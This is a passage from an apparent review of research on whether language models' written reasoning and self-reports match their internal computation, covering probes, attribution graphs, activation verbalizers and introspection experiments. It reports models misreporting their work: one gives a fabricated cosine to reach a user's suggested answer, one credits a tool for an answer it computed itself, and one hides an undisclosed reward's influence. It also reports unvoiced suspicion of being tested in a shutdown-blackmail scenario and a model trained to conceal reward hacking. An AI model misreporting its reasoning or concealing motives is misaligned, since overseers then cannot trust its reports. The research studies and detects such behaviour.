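They do differ on what kind of omission this is. Barez and colleagues distinguish between chains that are "lossy, not false" and chains that mislead. They call a chain lossy if the model partly remembers the answer to a sum but shows only the calculation, and misleading if the model follows a planted hint but presents an argument for the answer. The chain in the second case describes a decision process that the model didn't rely on. Zaman and Srivastava would put many of the hint cases in the first group. The electrical path case seems to belong in the second, since a reader would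 conclude that the model had misunderstood circuits, when it had chosen "closed" until somebody added a tag. Other cases may be milder, and a mention rate doesn't distinguish them from the misleading ones.

How much an omission matters also depends on why someone is reading the text. A rejected job applicant who suspects that her name counted against her needs to know whether it did. A chain that leaves this out is no use to her, however much its other sentences contributed to the decision. An engineer who wants to catch a model planning something harmful can tolerate many omissions, as long as the plan itself appears. METR's argument concerns the engineer's problem, while most of the evidence in Barez and colleagues' paper concerns the applicant's.

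Experiments could settle the dispute over how far hint tests generalise. A planted answer is unusually easy to use without writing anything, because the model only has to copy a letter. If METR is right, omissions should become rarer when using the hidden influence takes several steps, such as working out an answer from a coded message. Barez and colleagues' recommendation to verify every important use makes most sense if models can also leave out influences of that kind. Chen and colleagues' reward-hacking result is worrying but doesn't settle the dispute, because following those cues may not have required much written reasoning either. A more informative test would plant a cue that the model can't exploit without written steps and check whether a reader can find those steps in the text.

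## Comparing stated reasons with the network's internal activity

Hint tests only check for factors that a researcher has planted. To look for others, researchers with access to the model can record its activations and compare them with the reasons it gives.

### Reading, replacing and tracing activations

The cheapest tool is the probe, which researchers also used on chess networks. A simple probe calculates

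$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one point in the network, $w$ and $b$ are weights learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Suppose a model is completing the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and a probe for "Texas" returns 0.98. The activations then very probably contain information about Texas, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. The model may still not use it. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers compiled a rich catalogue of what networks' activations contain, from syntactic categories to the length of a sentence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that the field still has to be careful about what it concludes from the mere presence of information.

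Researchers test whether a model uses the information by replacing activations and checking whether the output changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model correctly completes the sentence with "Austin". They worked with features, which are patterns of activation that often correspond to a single concept. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, it named other state capitals.

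So the model's internal representation of the state affects its answer. The researchers also found direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, so the route through Texas isn't the only one. The swap doesn't measure how much that route matters in normal operation, because researchers can make a replacement much stronger than anything the model would produce itself. For example, they activated the synonym features at six times their normal strength to turn a request for an antonym into one for a synonym.

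An attribution graph is an attempt to map the routes from a prompt to an output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which has roughly four stages.

1. Train a more readable model to imitate part of the original's computation. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, few of them active at any one time.
2. Run it on a single prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature pushes later features and the output. Where the imitation differs from the original, add the difference as a correction, which nobody can interpret.
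3. Delete the weak connections, look at other texts that activate the remaining features, and label and group these features by hand.
4. Suppress or activate the groups in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Before the last stage, the graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the imitation. Some of the checks are weaker than they look, because the technique for suppressing features guarantees some agreement with the graph in the earlier layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. The hypothesis is also more credible if another model works the same way. *ADAG* (2026) reports a very similar two-step route from Dallas to Austin in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different company.

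Sometimes the graph supports the reason an expert would give. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a case in which Lindsey and colleagues told Claude about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Asked which other symptom to check for, Claude answered "visual disturbances". In the graph, the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and these activated features for its other signs. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude's leading suggestion became decreased appetite, a sign of the biliary disorder that was its alternative diagnosis. The possibility of pre-eclampsia would therefore be a good reason to ask about her eyesight, and it was probably one of Claude's reasons for suggesting it.

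### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly without writing any steps. The attribution graph shows two calculations running side by side.

| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read from the question | One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Intermediate result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer even though the estimate is slightly off.

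The last-digit calculation uses a feature that works like one entry in an addition table, for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that they had labelled the feature correctly.

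When asked how it had got 95, the model said that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. This is how schools teach addition, and it is a good justification for 95. But in the graph, the rough estimate takes the place of carrying.

Barez and colleagues use this example of a hidden shortcut to illustrate an account that is incomplete but not false. That seems too kind. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, so part of its explanation fits, but "carried the 1" describes a different method rather than abbreviating "the sum is near 92". An equally short explanation, "the sum is about 92 and ends in 5", would have been accurate.

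Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding emerged as training adjusted the weights to improve its predictions. Nothing in this process required the explanation to match the method. Like the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, the model gave the explanation anyone would expect. The result doesn't show that models never carry. The model gave this explanation after its answer, and a model that writes out a long sum digit by digit may well use the carried digits.

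### Working backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues also compared three short calculations in which the model wrote out its steps.

| Problem | What the model wrote | What the graph suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Find the square root of 0.64 | The correct root, 0.8 | It took the square root of 64 |
| Find the cosine of 23423 | A value it claimed to get from a calculator | It guessed |
| Find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, when the user reports getting 4 by hand | A cosine of 0.8, which leads to 4 | It divided 4 by 5 |

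The model had no calculator and couldn't work out this cosine directly. The true value is about 0.76 if the number is in radians and 0.92 if it is in degrees, so 0.8 is wrong either way. But it is the number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. In the graph, the 0.8 comes from the user's 4 and the 5 the model was about to multiply by.

The researchers then suppressed the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", and each time the model became less likely to write 0.8. They also changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem the model's steps consistently led to the new number, but in the square root problem it kept finding that the root of 64 is 8.

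Changing the suggestion is an ordinary hint test, and it would have revealed the hint's influence without a graph. The graph also shows where the hint entered the calculation. The model uses the written 0.8 in its next step, where it multiplies it by 5. If somebody changed the 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well answer 3, and a test that corrupts one step would then count the chain of thought as faithful. But the model presents 0.8 as the cosine of 23423, when it had picked that number to reach 4.

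### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The labels and groups also involve judgement, and the published diagrams simplify the graphs further.

A more specific gap concerns attention, which moves information between tokens. The method copies the original model's attention patterns and treats them as fixed, without tracing what caused them. In the cosine problem, the graph therefore shows how the model used the user's answer but not why it attended to that answer, which someone asking for the model's reasons would probably want to know. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features connected with flattery or with using hints played a part, but their graph doesn't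 contain them.

These limits make positive findings more informative than negative ones. If a graph shows the model dividing 4 by 5, and suppressing the "4" changes what it writes, that is good evidence that the model worked backwards. When the graph shows no calculation, as in the problem without a hint, the method may have missed one. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find. They warn that in a safety audit, finding nothing worrying would be only modest evidence that the model is harmless.

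### Answers that a probe can read early

Tracing a chain of thought with thousands of tokens in this way would take a lot of work. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a simpler question in *Reasoning Theater*: how early in the chain can one tell which option the model will choose? They compared three predictions at many points along each chain from two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS.

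- A probe predicted the final answer from the activations so far. Ordinary probes on a single token did little better than chance, so the researchers used one that learns which tokens to give most weight.
- The researchers interrupted the model and made it choose an option at once.
- Another language model, the monitor, read the text so far and judged whether the model had settled on an option. It could also reply that the text didn't show this yet.

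On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recalling facts, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the beginning, long before the monitor was. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

The researchers measured this by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose as the chain went on. A difference near 0 means that the two rose at about the same rate.

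| Model | Difference on easier questions (MMLU-Redux) | Difference on harder questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is stark for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, the difference on hard questions is still about half as large as on easy ones, so difficulty explains only part of it.

One easy question was about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% as soon as DeepSeek-R1 had read the question, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The result was different for a question about the programming language Python. The probe at first gave the highest probability to the answer that was right for Python 2, and this changed at about the point where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

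Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of chain "performative", which is a slight overstatement. Being able to predict the final answer with a probe doesn't show that the later text is useless, since people also check answers they are fairly sure of, and the check usually confirms them. The forced answers are better evidence, because they show that the model could have stopped. On MMLU-Redux, stopping as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. The chain was therefore mostly unnecessary for getting the answer right. It also left out how little doubt there was, which a reader would want to know.

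The researchers also counted places where the text changes direction, such as a sudden realisation or a return to an earlier step. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, these turns made up 2.0% of the steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout, and 4.5% in the others. That is a smaller difference than the one in the researchers' summary, where they write that the turns occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. A written "wait" is some evidence of real uncertainty, but the researchers found that neither the written turn nor the change in the probe consistently came first.

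### Putting activations into words

A probe can only detect something a researcher has already thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to remove this restriction by training a model to describe activations freely. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, presents the method as a way to understand what Claude "thinks but doesn't say".

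1. Record the activations $h$ at one token and one layer of the model under study.
2. Insert $h$ into the prompt of a verbalizer, a copy of the model that writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. Give only these paragraphs to a reconstructor, a shortened copy of the model that turns them back into a list of numbers, $\hat h$.
4. Reward the verbalizer when $\hat h$ is close to $h$, adjust the reconstructor to bring it closer, and repeat with other activations.

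The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average leaves an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction leaves 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The finished autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score doesn't require the paragraphs to be true, or even readable. Without initial training the verbalizer produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on examples written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages and listed what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this introduces unknown biases. The descriptions therefore begin as imitations of one model's guesses about another, much as the bird system in an earlier section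 learned from people who were only describing birds.

The method nevertheless led to some discoveries about Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt's one obvious cue, the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

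In another case, the model had to use a software tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The answer was right, but a user would have wrongly believed that it came from the tool.

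The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. In one test, the model could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, but didn't. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, such descriptions appeared in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion in its own text. In ordinary programming sessions, used for comparison, the rate was 2 in 50. These figures don't show whether the suspicion affected what the model did, so they don't establish that it was a reason for the model's choices.

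### Are the descriptions themselves faithful?

A description of an activation is itself an explanation, so it can be plausible but false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that theirs often contain invented details. The description for a passage about Korean historical records, for example, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though only on average.

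All of this concerns claims about the text the model had read, which anyone can check. The same rules of thumb may not work for claims about what the model suspects or intends, because there are no known correct answers to compare those claims with.

Editing a description and checking how the model's output changes is a more direct test. Opus 4.6 ended a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit", and the description from the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, though, and some of the results were odd.

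In a better example, the prompt asked for an odd number, but a note in the system instructions promised a reward for even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations and altered the activations to match, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't name any number the model should produce, so this is decent evidence that the description had identified something that influenced the choice. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it in the public version of the model.

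Ordinary benchmarks are much weaker evidence. The researchers scored the descriptions on five tasks, such as inferring a user's occupation from the conversation, and the scores rose during training. But they concede that a language model that simply read the input, without access to the activations, would probably do very well on all five. A verbalizer could therefore get a high score by recovering the topic from the activation and guessing the rest as an outside reader would. A stronger test would require the descriptions to beat a reader who sees only the same text, a comparison similar to the one with observers in Nisbett and Bellows's job-application study.

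Cases where the obvious guess is wrong would also make better tests. Someone who sees only "36 + 59 = 95" would guess that the model carried a 1, so a description that mentioned a rough sum near 92 would be unlikely to come from guessing alone. Even then, the description would cover only what the activations contain at one point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method can't yet reveal the algorithm a model uses.

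The results also depend on which layer the researchers read. They studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that its makers had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system and to conceal this. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network often named the flaws as a known phenomenon, which helped automated investigators find the hidden motive. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned some of the individual flaws but not the idea that connects them. So a motive may be missing from a description only because the researchers read the wrong layer.

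### Words the model is disposed to say

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, translates activations into words without training a second model to write about them. As Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, explain it, the lens for layer $\ell$ is the average

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

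where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $L$ is the last layer. Each term is a gradient. It measures how a tiny change in the middle of the network would alter the activations from which the model produces this token and later ones. Researchers calculate the average over a large body of ordinary text. They then multiply an activation by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into probabilities for words, just as the model does with its final activations.

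The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the network's activations, and these directions together are called J-space. If the activations at "Dallas" pointed strongly in the direction for "Texas", the model would be disposed to say "Texas", now or later, even if it never did. The lens is less prone to fabrication than a verbalizer because it contains no language model that could generate a false account. But it returns single tokens rather than statements, and because it is averaged over ordinary text, it may fit an unusual prompt badly.

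In October 2026, Wang and colleagues used the lens to detect unfaithful chains of thought. They took pairs of chains for the same question, one labelled faithful by a benchmark and the other unfaithful, and averaged the differences between their activations at each layer and each stage of the chain. They then used the lens to turn these differences into words. The words for faithful chains had more to do with the question's context and with checking, especially towards the end, while those for unfaithful chains were mostly about explaining and reporting, with words about the context dropping off early. Finally, they used a simple classifier to label new chains by how closely they matched these patterns and how the match changed over the chain.

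The classifier was scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful chains and the share of unfaithful chains that it labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Over five sets of questions, it averaged 0.749 for a Qwen3 model and 0.737 for a Llama model, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best competing method for each model. Lanham and colleagues' test, which cuts the chain short, matched the labels fairly well on some sets (0.722 on questions about common misconceptions) but little better than guessing on others (0.505 on difficult biology questions).

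A classifier that is wrong a quarter of the time can't establish whether a particular applicant received the true reason for a rejection. It also learns whatever the benchmark's labels measure, so if they missed a kind of unfaithfulness, it wouldn't be trained to detect it. A difference in activations between two groups of chains is still a correlation, even if the lens makes it readable. The result is more useful for choosing which chains to examine more closely.

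### Can sentences describe parallel computation?

All of these methods have to deal with many processes happening in a network at once. Barez and colleagues argue that this may limit the faithfulness of *any* chain of thought from today's models. To divide 24 by 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise 24 from the multiplication table for 8, and carry out a division, all at the same time. In their view, a chain of thought can capture at most one of these routes, so it usually omits factors that mattered.

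The routes can also substitute for each other. For example, a model still answers that the square root of 144 is 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from the solution. When researchers disable one part of a network and another part takes over, they call it the Hydra effect. This makes it hard to tell which route produced the answer, even for someone who can see all the activations. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the direct evidence comes from smaller models.

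Using attribution graphs, Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in the network's computation for almost every prompt they studied. They say that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the mechanisms faithfully. Although words come one after another, they can still describe processes that happened at the same time, as in "I estimated that the sum was near 92 and separately worked out that it ended in 5."

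The more serious problem is that a short account has to leave a lot out. But the standard Barez and colleagues propose requires only the causally important parts, and they cite the philosopher Will Fleisher's argument that an idealised model of a computation can be enough for understanding it. An underground map, for example, gets the distances wrong but is still useful because it correctly shows where to change trains.

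Whether a simplification is acceptable depends on how well it predicts the effects of changes. The account of 36 + 59 in terms of rough size and last digit omits nearly everything in the network, yet the same account of the last digit correctly predicted what would happen to the year in the *Polymer* citation. The carrying story is also short, but it doesn't describe the computation and would give no reason to expect separate features for size and last digit.

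Distributed computation is a good reason to doubt that a model can explain its choices completely, but a weak reason to doubt that it can summarize them faithfully. It also doesn't explain why the model gave the wrong summary of how it added. The difference between learning to add and learning to talk about adding explains that better. The argument from distributed computation is strongest when many small influences matter and none dominates, as might happen when a model ranks job applicants. An honest answer might then be that no short list of reasons accounts for the choice.

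### A log of beliefs, goals and reasons

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers describes what a full solution would look like. He proposes building systems that record all of an AI system's relevant propositional attitudes over time, which he calls "thought logging". A propositional attitude is a state such as believing that it is raining or wanting the train to be on time. People explain each other in these terms, and Chalmers expects them to be central to explaining AI systems too. A log could also record reasons by showing which beliefs and goals led to which others.

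For the cosine problem, such a log might contain these entries:

- Belief: the user got 4.
- Belief: the next step multiplies the cosine by 5.
- Goal: finish with the user's answer.
- Decision: write 0.8, because 0.8 × 5 = 4.

Lindsey and colleagues' graph supports something like the first, second and fourth entries. The goal is a guess, because the graph doesn't trace why the model turned to the user's answer.

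Existing tools provide only parts of such a log. A feature for Texas represents a concept, but not the belief that Dallas is in Texas. Natural language autoencoders produce whole statements, but some are true and others are invented. A log would also have to separate what a system believes from what it only represents, like the winning sacrifices that Leela's network represented but didn't play.

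## Asking a model why it chose

Comparing a model's stated reasons with its activations takes access to the network and a lot of work, but anyone can ask a model why it chose something. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer was false, but one false answer doesn't show how accurate such self-reports are in general. To measure that, researchers need choices whose real reasons they already know, for example because they trained those reasons into the model.

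### Preferences with known weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom makes only one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chooses between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ in the same five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character chooses the option with the higher total

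$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i,$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value for that attribute, rescaled so that square metres and decibels are comparable.

The following invented choice has only three attributes, with values from 0 to 1.

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Flat A | Flat B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling height | 80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
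| Floor area | −60 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −54 | −24 |
| Quiet | 30 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 24 | 18 |
| Total | | | | 10 | 34 |

Macbeth chooses flat B, which is smaller and noisier than flat A, because it is smaller. If both flats had B's floor area, A would win by 40 points to 34. The researchers made the weights random so that nobody could guess a reason like this from common sense.

They trained both models on 50 choices by each character. The training data never mentioned the weights. Each model then made 5,000 new choices, from which the researchers estimated the weights it was using. These correlated strongly with the intended weights (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini), so the training had worked.

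Finally, they showed each model ten more pairs of options per character and told it to report only how heavily it was weighting each attribute, not its decision. Every request was a separate conversation, so the model could not see any choices from which to infer the weights, as an observer might. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the ones the models were using.

| Weights and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
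|---|---|---|
| Trained-in weights, reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained-in weights, reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained-in weights, reports after further training on self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights nobody trained in, before training on self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights nobody trained in, after training on self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that common sense barely helped in guessing the random weights. The models had learned to report something never stated in their training examples. A correlation of 0.54 is modest, because the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual weights.

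To train the models on self-report, Plunkett and colleagues showed them the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. After this training, the reports accounted for about 55% of the variation. The highest correlation found in similar studies of people is about 0.80.

The gain also carried over to 100 new characters. The models had not been trained on these characters' preferences and had to rely on their own ideas about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. This is encouraging, but common sense is harder to rule out as an explanation in this case. It probably shaped both the choices and the reports, as it did when people judged an applicant's intelligence in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment. The training may only have taught the models to express sensible guesses on a scale from −100 to 100. Having a second model guess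 the first model's weights would have helped to settle this.

The reports also describe a general policy rather than the reason for a single choice. A model that gave ceiling height a weight of 80 would be right about Macbeth, but "because of the ceilings" would be the wrong explanation for choosing flat B. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth may have taught the model, as a side effect, to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly, much as someone who practises a role for weeks may learn to describe the character.

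### Does a model know more about itself than an observer does?

Nisbett and Wilson counted a person's report as evidence of introspection only if it was more accurate than an observer's guess. The corresponding test for language models compares model A with a different model, B, after both have learned from the same data about A.

$$\text{advantage} = \text{accuracy of A about A} - \text{accuracy of B about A}$$

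If the advantage is positive, A seems to have privileged access, meaning information about itself that the shared data didn't supply. (B may also just be a slower learner, so it helps to reverse the roles or to choose a more capable B.)

Felix Binder and colleagues reported in 2024 that, after training, each model predicted its own responses better than other models could. But as Plunkett and colleagues point out, a model could do this by simulating itself. If asked for the second letter of the answer it would give, it could work out the answer internally and pick out the letter. It could do this without any information about why it would give that answer.

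Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, went further by asking about the network's internals. They trained models to give three kinds of explanation of a target model.

- What a feature represents. If a pattern of activation appears at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
- What happens when researchers replace an activation. The model reads "Paris is the capital of", they insert activations from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer has to predict whether the output changes and to what.
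- Which parts of the input matter. The explainer predicts whether the answer would change if the researchers deleted "Hint: B", for example.

They report an advantage for self-explanation in all three. In the feature experiments, the target model was Llama-3.1-8B. Each explainer received a feature's activation pattern in place of a word and described it. A judge model scored each description against a reference description. A second score measured how well descriptions of complete activations predicted where those activations would occur. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

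| Explainer | Match with the reference description | Prediction from descriptions of complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
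| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target's predecessor did just as well as the target. Having similar activations seems to help, and a close relative has those too. The 70-billion-parameter model works with longer lists of numbers, so the researchers had to add a component that converts the target's activations. When they prepared this component in advance to line up the two models' activations, the larger model's second score rose from 12.6 to 33.8. Every explainer also received the activation it had to describe, so the outsiders had the information but were worse at interpreting it. The target's advantage is real and could be useful to researchers, but it is more like familiarity with how the activations encode information than like private knowledge.

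The reference descriptions are a further complication because they came from an automatic method rather than from known facts about the network. On one of the scores, the trained explainers did slightly better than the references they had learned from.

Siyuan Song and colleagues reached more sceptical conclusions in two papers from 2025. In the first, they tested models' judgements about language and found that the similarity between models largely explained any advantage in self-report, according to the summary by Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. That fits the results for the Llama models well. The second paper argues that a causal link between a model's state and its report isn't enough for introspection. According to Singh and colleagues, the paper requires a report to be more reliable than anything a third party could achieve with the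 same computation or less, and shows that some apparent successes fail this test.

### Checking explanations of everyday behaviour

Trained-in preferences and planted hints are artificial. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and tested explanations of it by editing the prompt. In one case, somebody had asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program with a function that picks a random number:

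`randomNum(max, min) = Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`

With the inputs 10 and 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9 and the second adds 2, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma wrote that it lay between 2 and 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. "Upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The names had caused the mistake by suggesting an ordinary range.

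The study automated this kind of detective work in four stages.

1. Run the model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out an unexpected behaviour.
3. Have this investigator run 5 to 15 experiments. Each one changes the prompt, collects new responses, and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs.
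4. Have an independent judge rate how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

Some of the causes were surprising. One model turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "love" in place of "hooked on", the story stayed a comedy.

Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the investigator's experiments, because many of the investigator's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. They count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. Renaming Gemma's inputs changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim counts as true. The false claims are hard to spot because the investigator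 had thought them worth testing. The researchers also removed experiments that changed several things at once, and behaviours that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna.

In the stricter form of simulatability, the observer must answer questions about an altered input, and an explanation is good if it helps them tell true claims from false ones.

The researchers first used the claims to test three tools that read activations, including the natural language autoencoders that put activations into words. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether each edit would matter, either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of a tool. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The autoencoders' descriptions explicitly stated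 that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined the autoencoders' published successes, such as the case of English prompts that got Russian answers, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour.

Next they asked the models themselves about the claims. After a model answered the question about the random numbers, for example, they might ask it to say yes or no to whether renaming the inputs would have changed its answer. This is much closer to asking for a reason than the experiment with Macbeth's flat, because it concerns a particular response that the model has already given. Two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, became much better at this after training on other investigations. They also improved on planted hints, which their training hadn't included. On everyday behaviour,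 they ended up about as good as Opus 4.8, which saw only the same conversation. The difference was at most 0.03 on every set of claims, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

That suggests the models weren't using much private information. To test this directly, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data about themselves and on data about each other. In both cases, the other model predicted the effects of the edits as well as the model itself did.

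This doesn't contradict everything that Li and colleagues found. A model could describe its own features better than an outsider and still be no better at predicting the effect of a change in wording. Li and colleagues also found an advantage in predicting the effect of deleting a planted hint, but a hint is a single known cue, whereas everyday behaviour can have many causes. Two models with 8 billion parameters are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. But the everyday cases are the relevant ones for someone who wants to know why a model gave an odd answer, and a well-informed outsider did just as well in those cases.

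Free-form explanations were less reliable than yes-or-no answers. After training on the investigator's explanations, the larger Qwen model correctly attributed its answer to a hint more often (68% accuracy, up from 59%), but the smaller one didn't improve. On everyday behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones. The models had learned to sound like an investigator who has run the experiments, but their confident, specific claims about what would have changed the response were often wrong.

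Anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly, so these predictions aren't needed for their own sake. The researchers see them as practice for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. The results give little reason to trust a model's own answer to such a question.

### Planting a concept in the activations

Researchers can also establish what a correct self-report would be by changing a model's activations, then asking the model whether it detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026) calls this concept injection and describes how he did it with several Claude models.

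To get a pattern for a concept such as "dust", he recorded the activations at one layer after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for many other words:

$$v_{\text{dust}} = h_{\text{dust}} - \bar h_{\text{other words}}.$$

He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials he added a multiple of $v_{\text{dust}}$ to the activations while the model read the end of the question and wrote its answer. The text was the same in all trials, so the model couldn't get the answer from it.

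A report counted as correct only if it stated that there was an injected thought, named the right concept, did so before the concept had otherwise appeared in the text, and was coherent. The third condition matters because a model that has just written "dust" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

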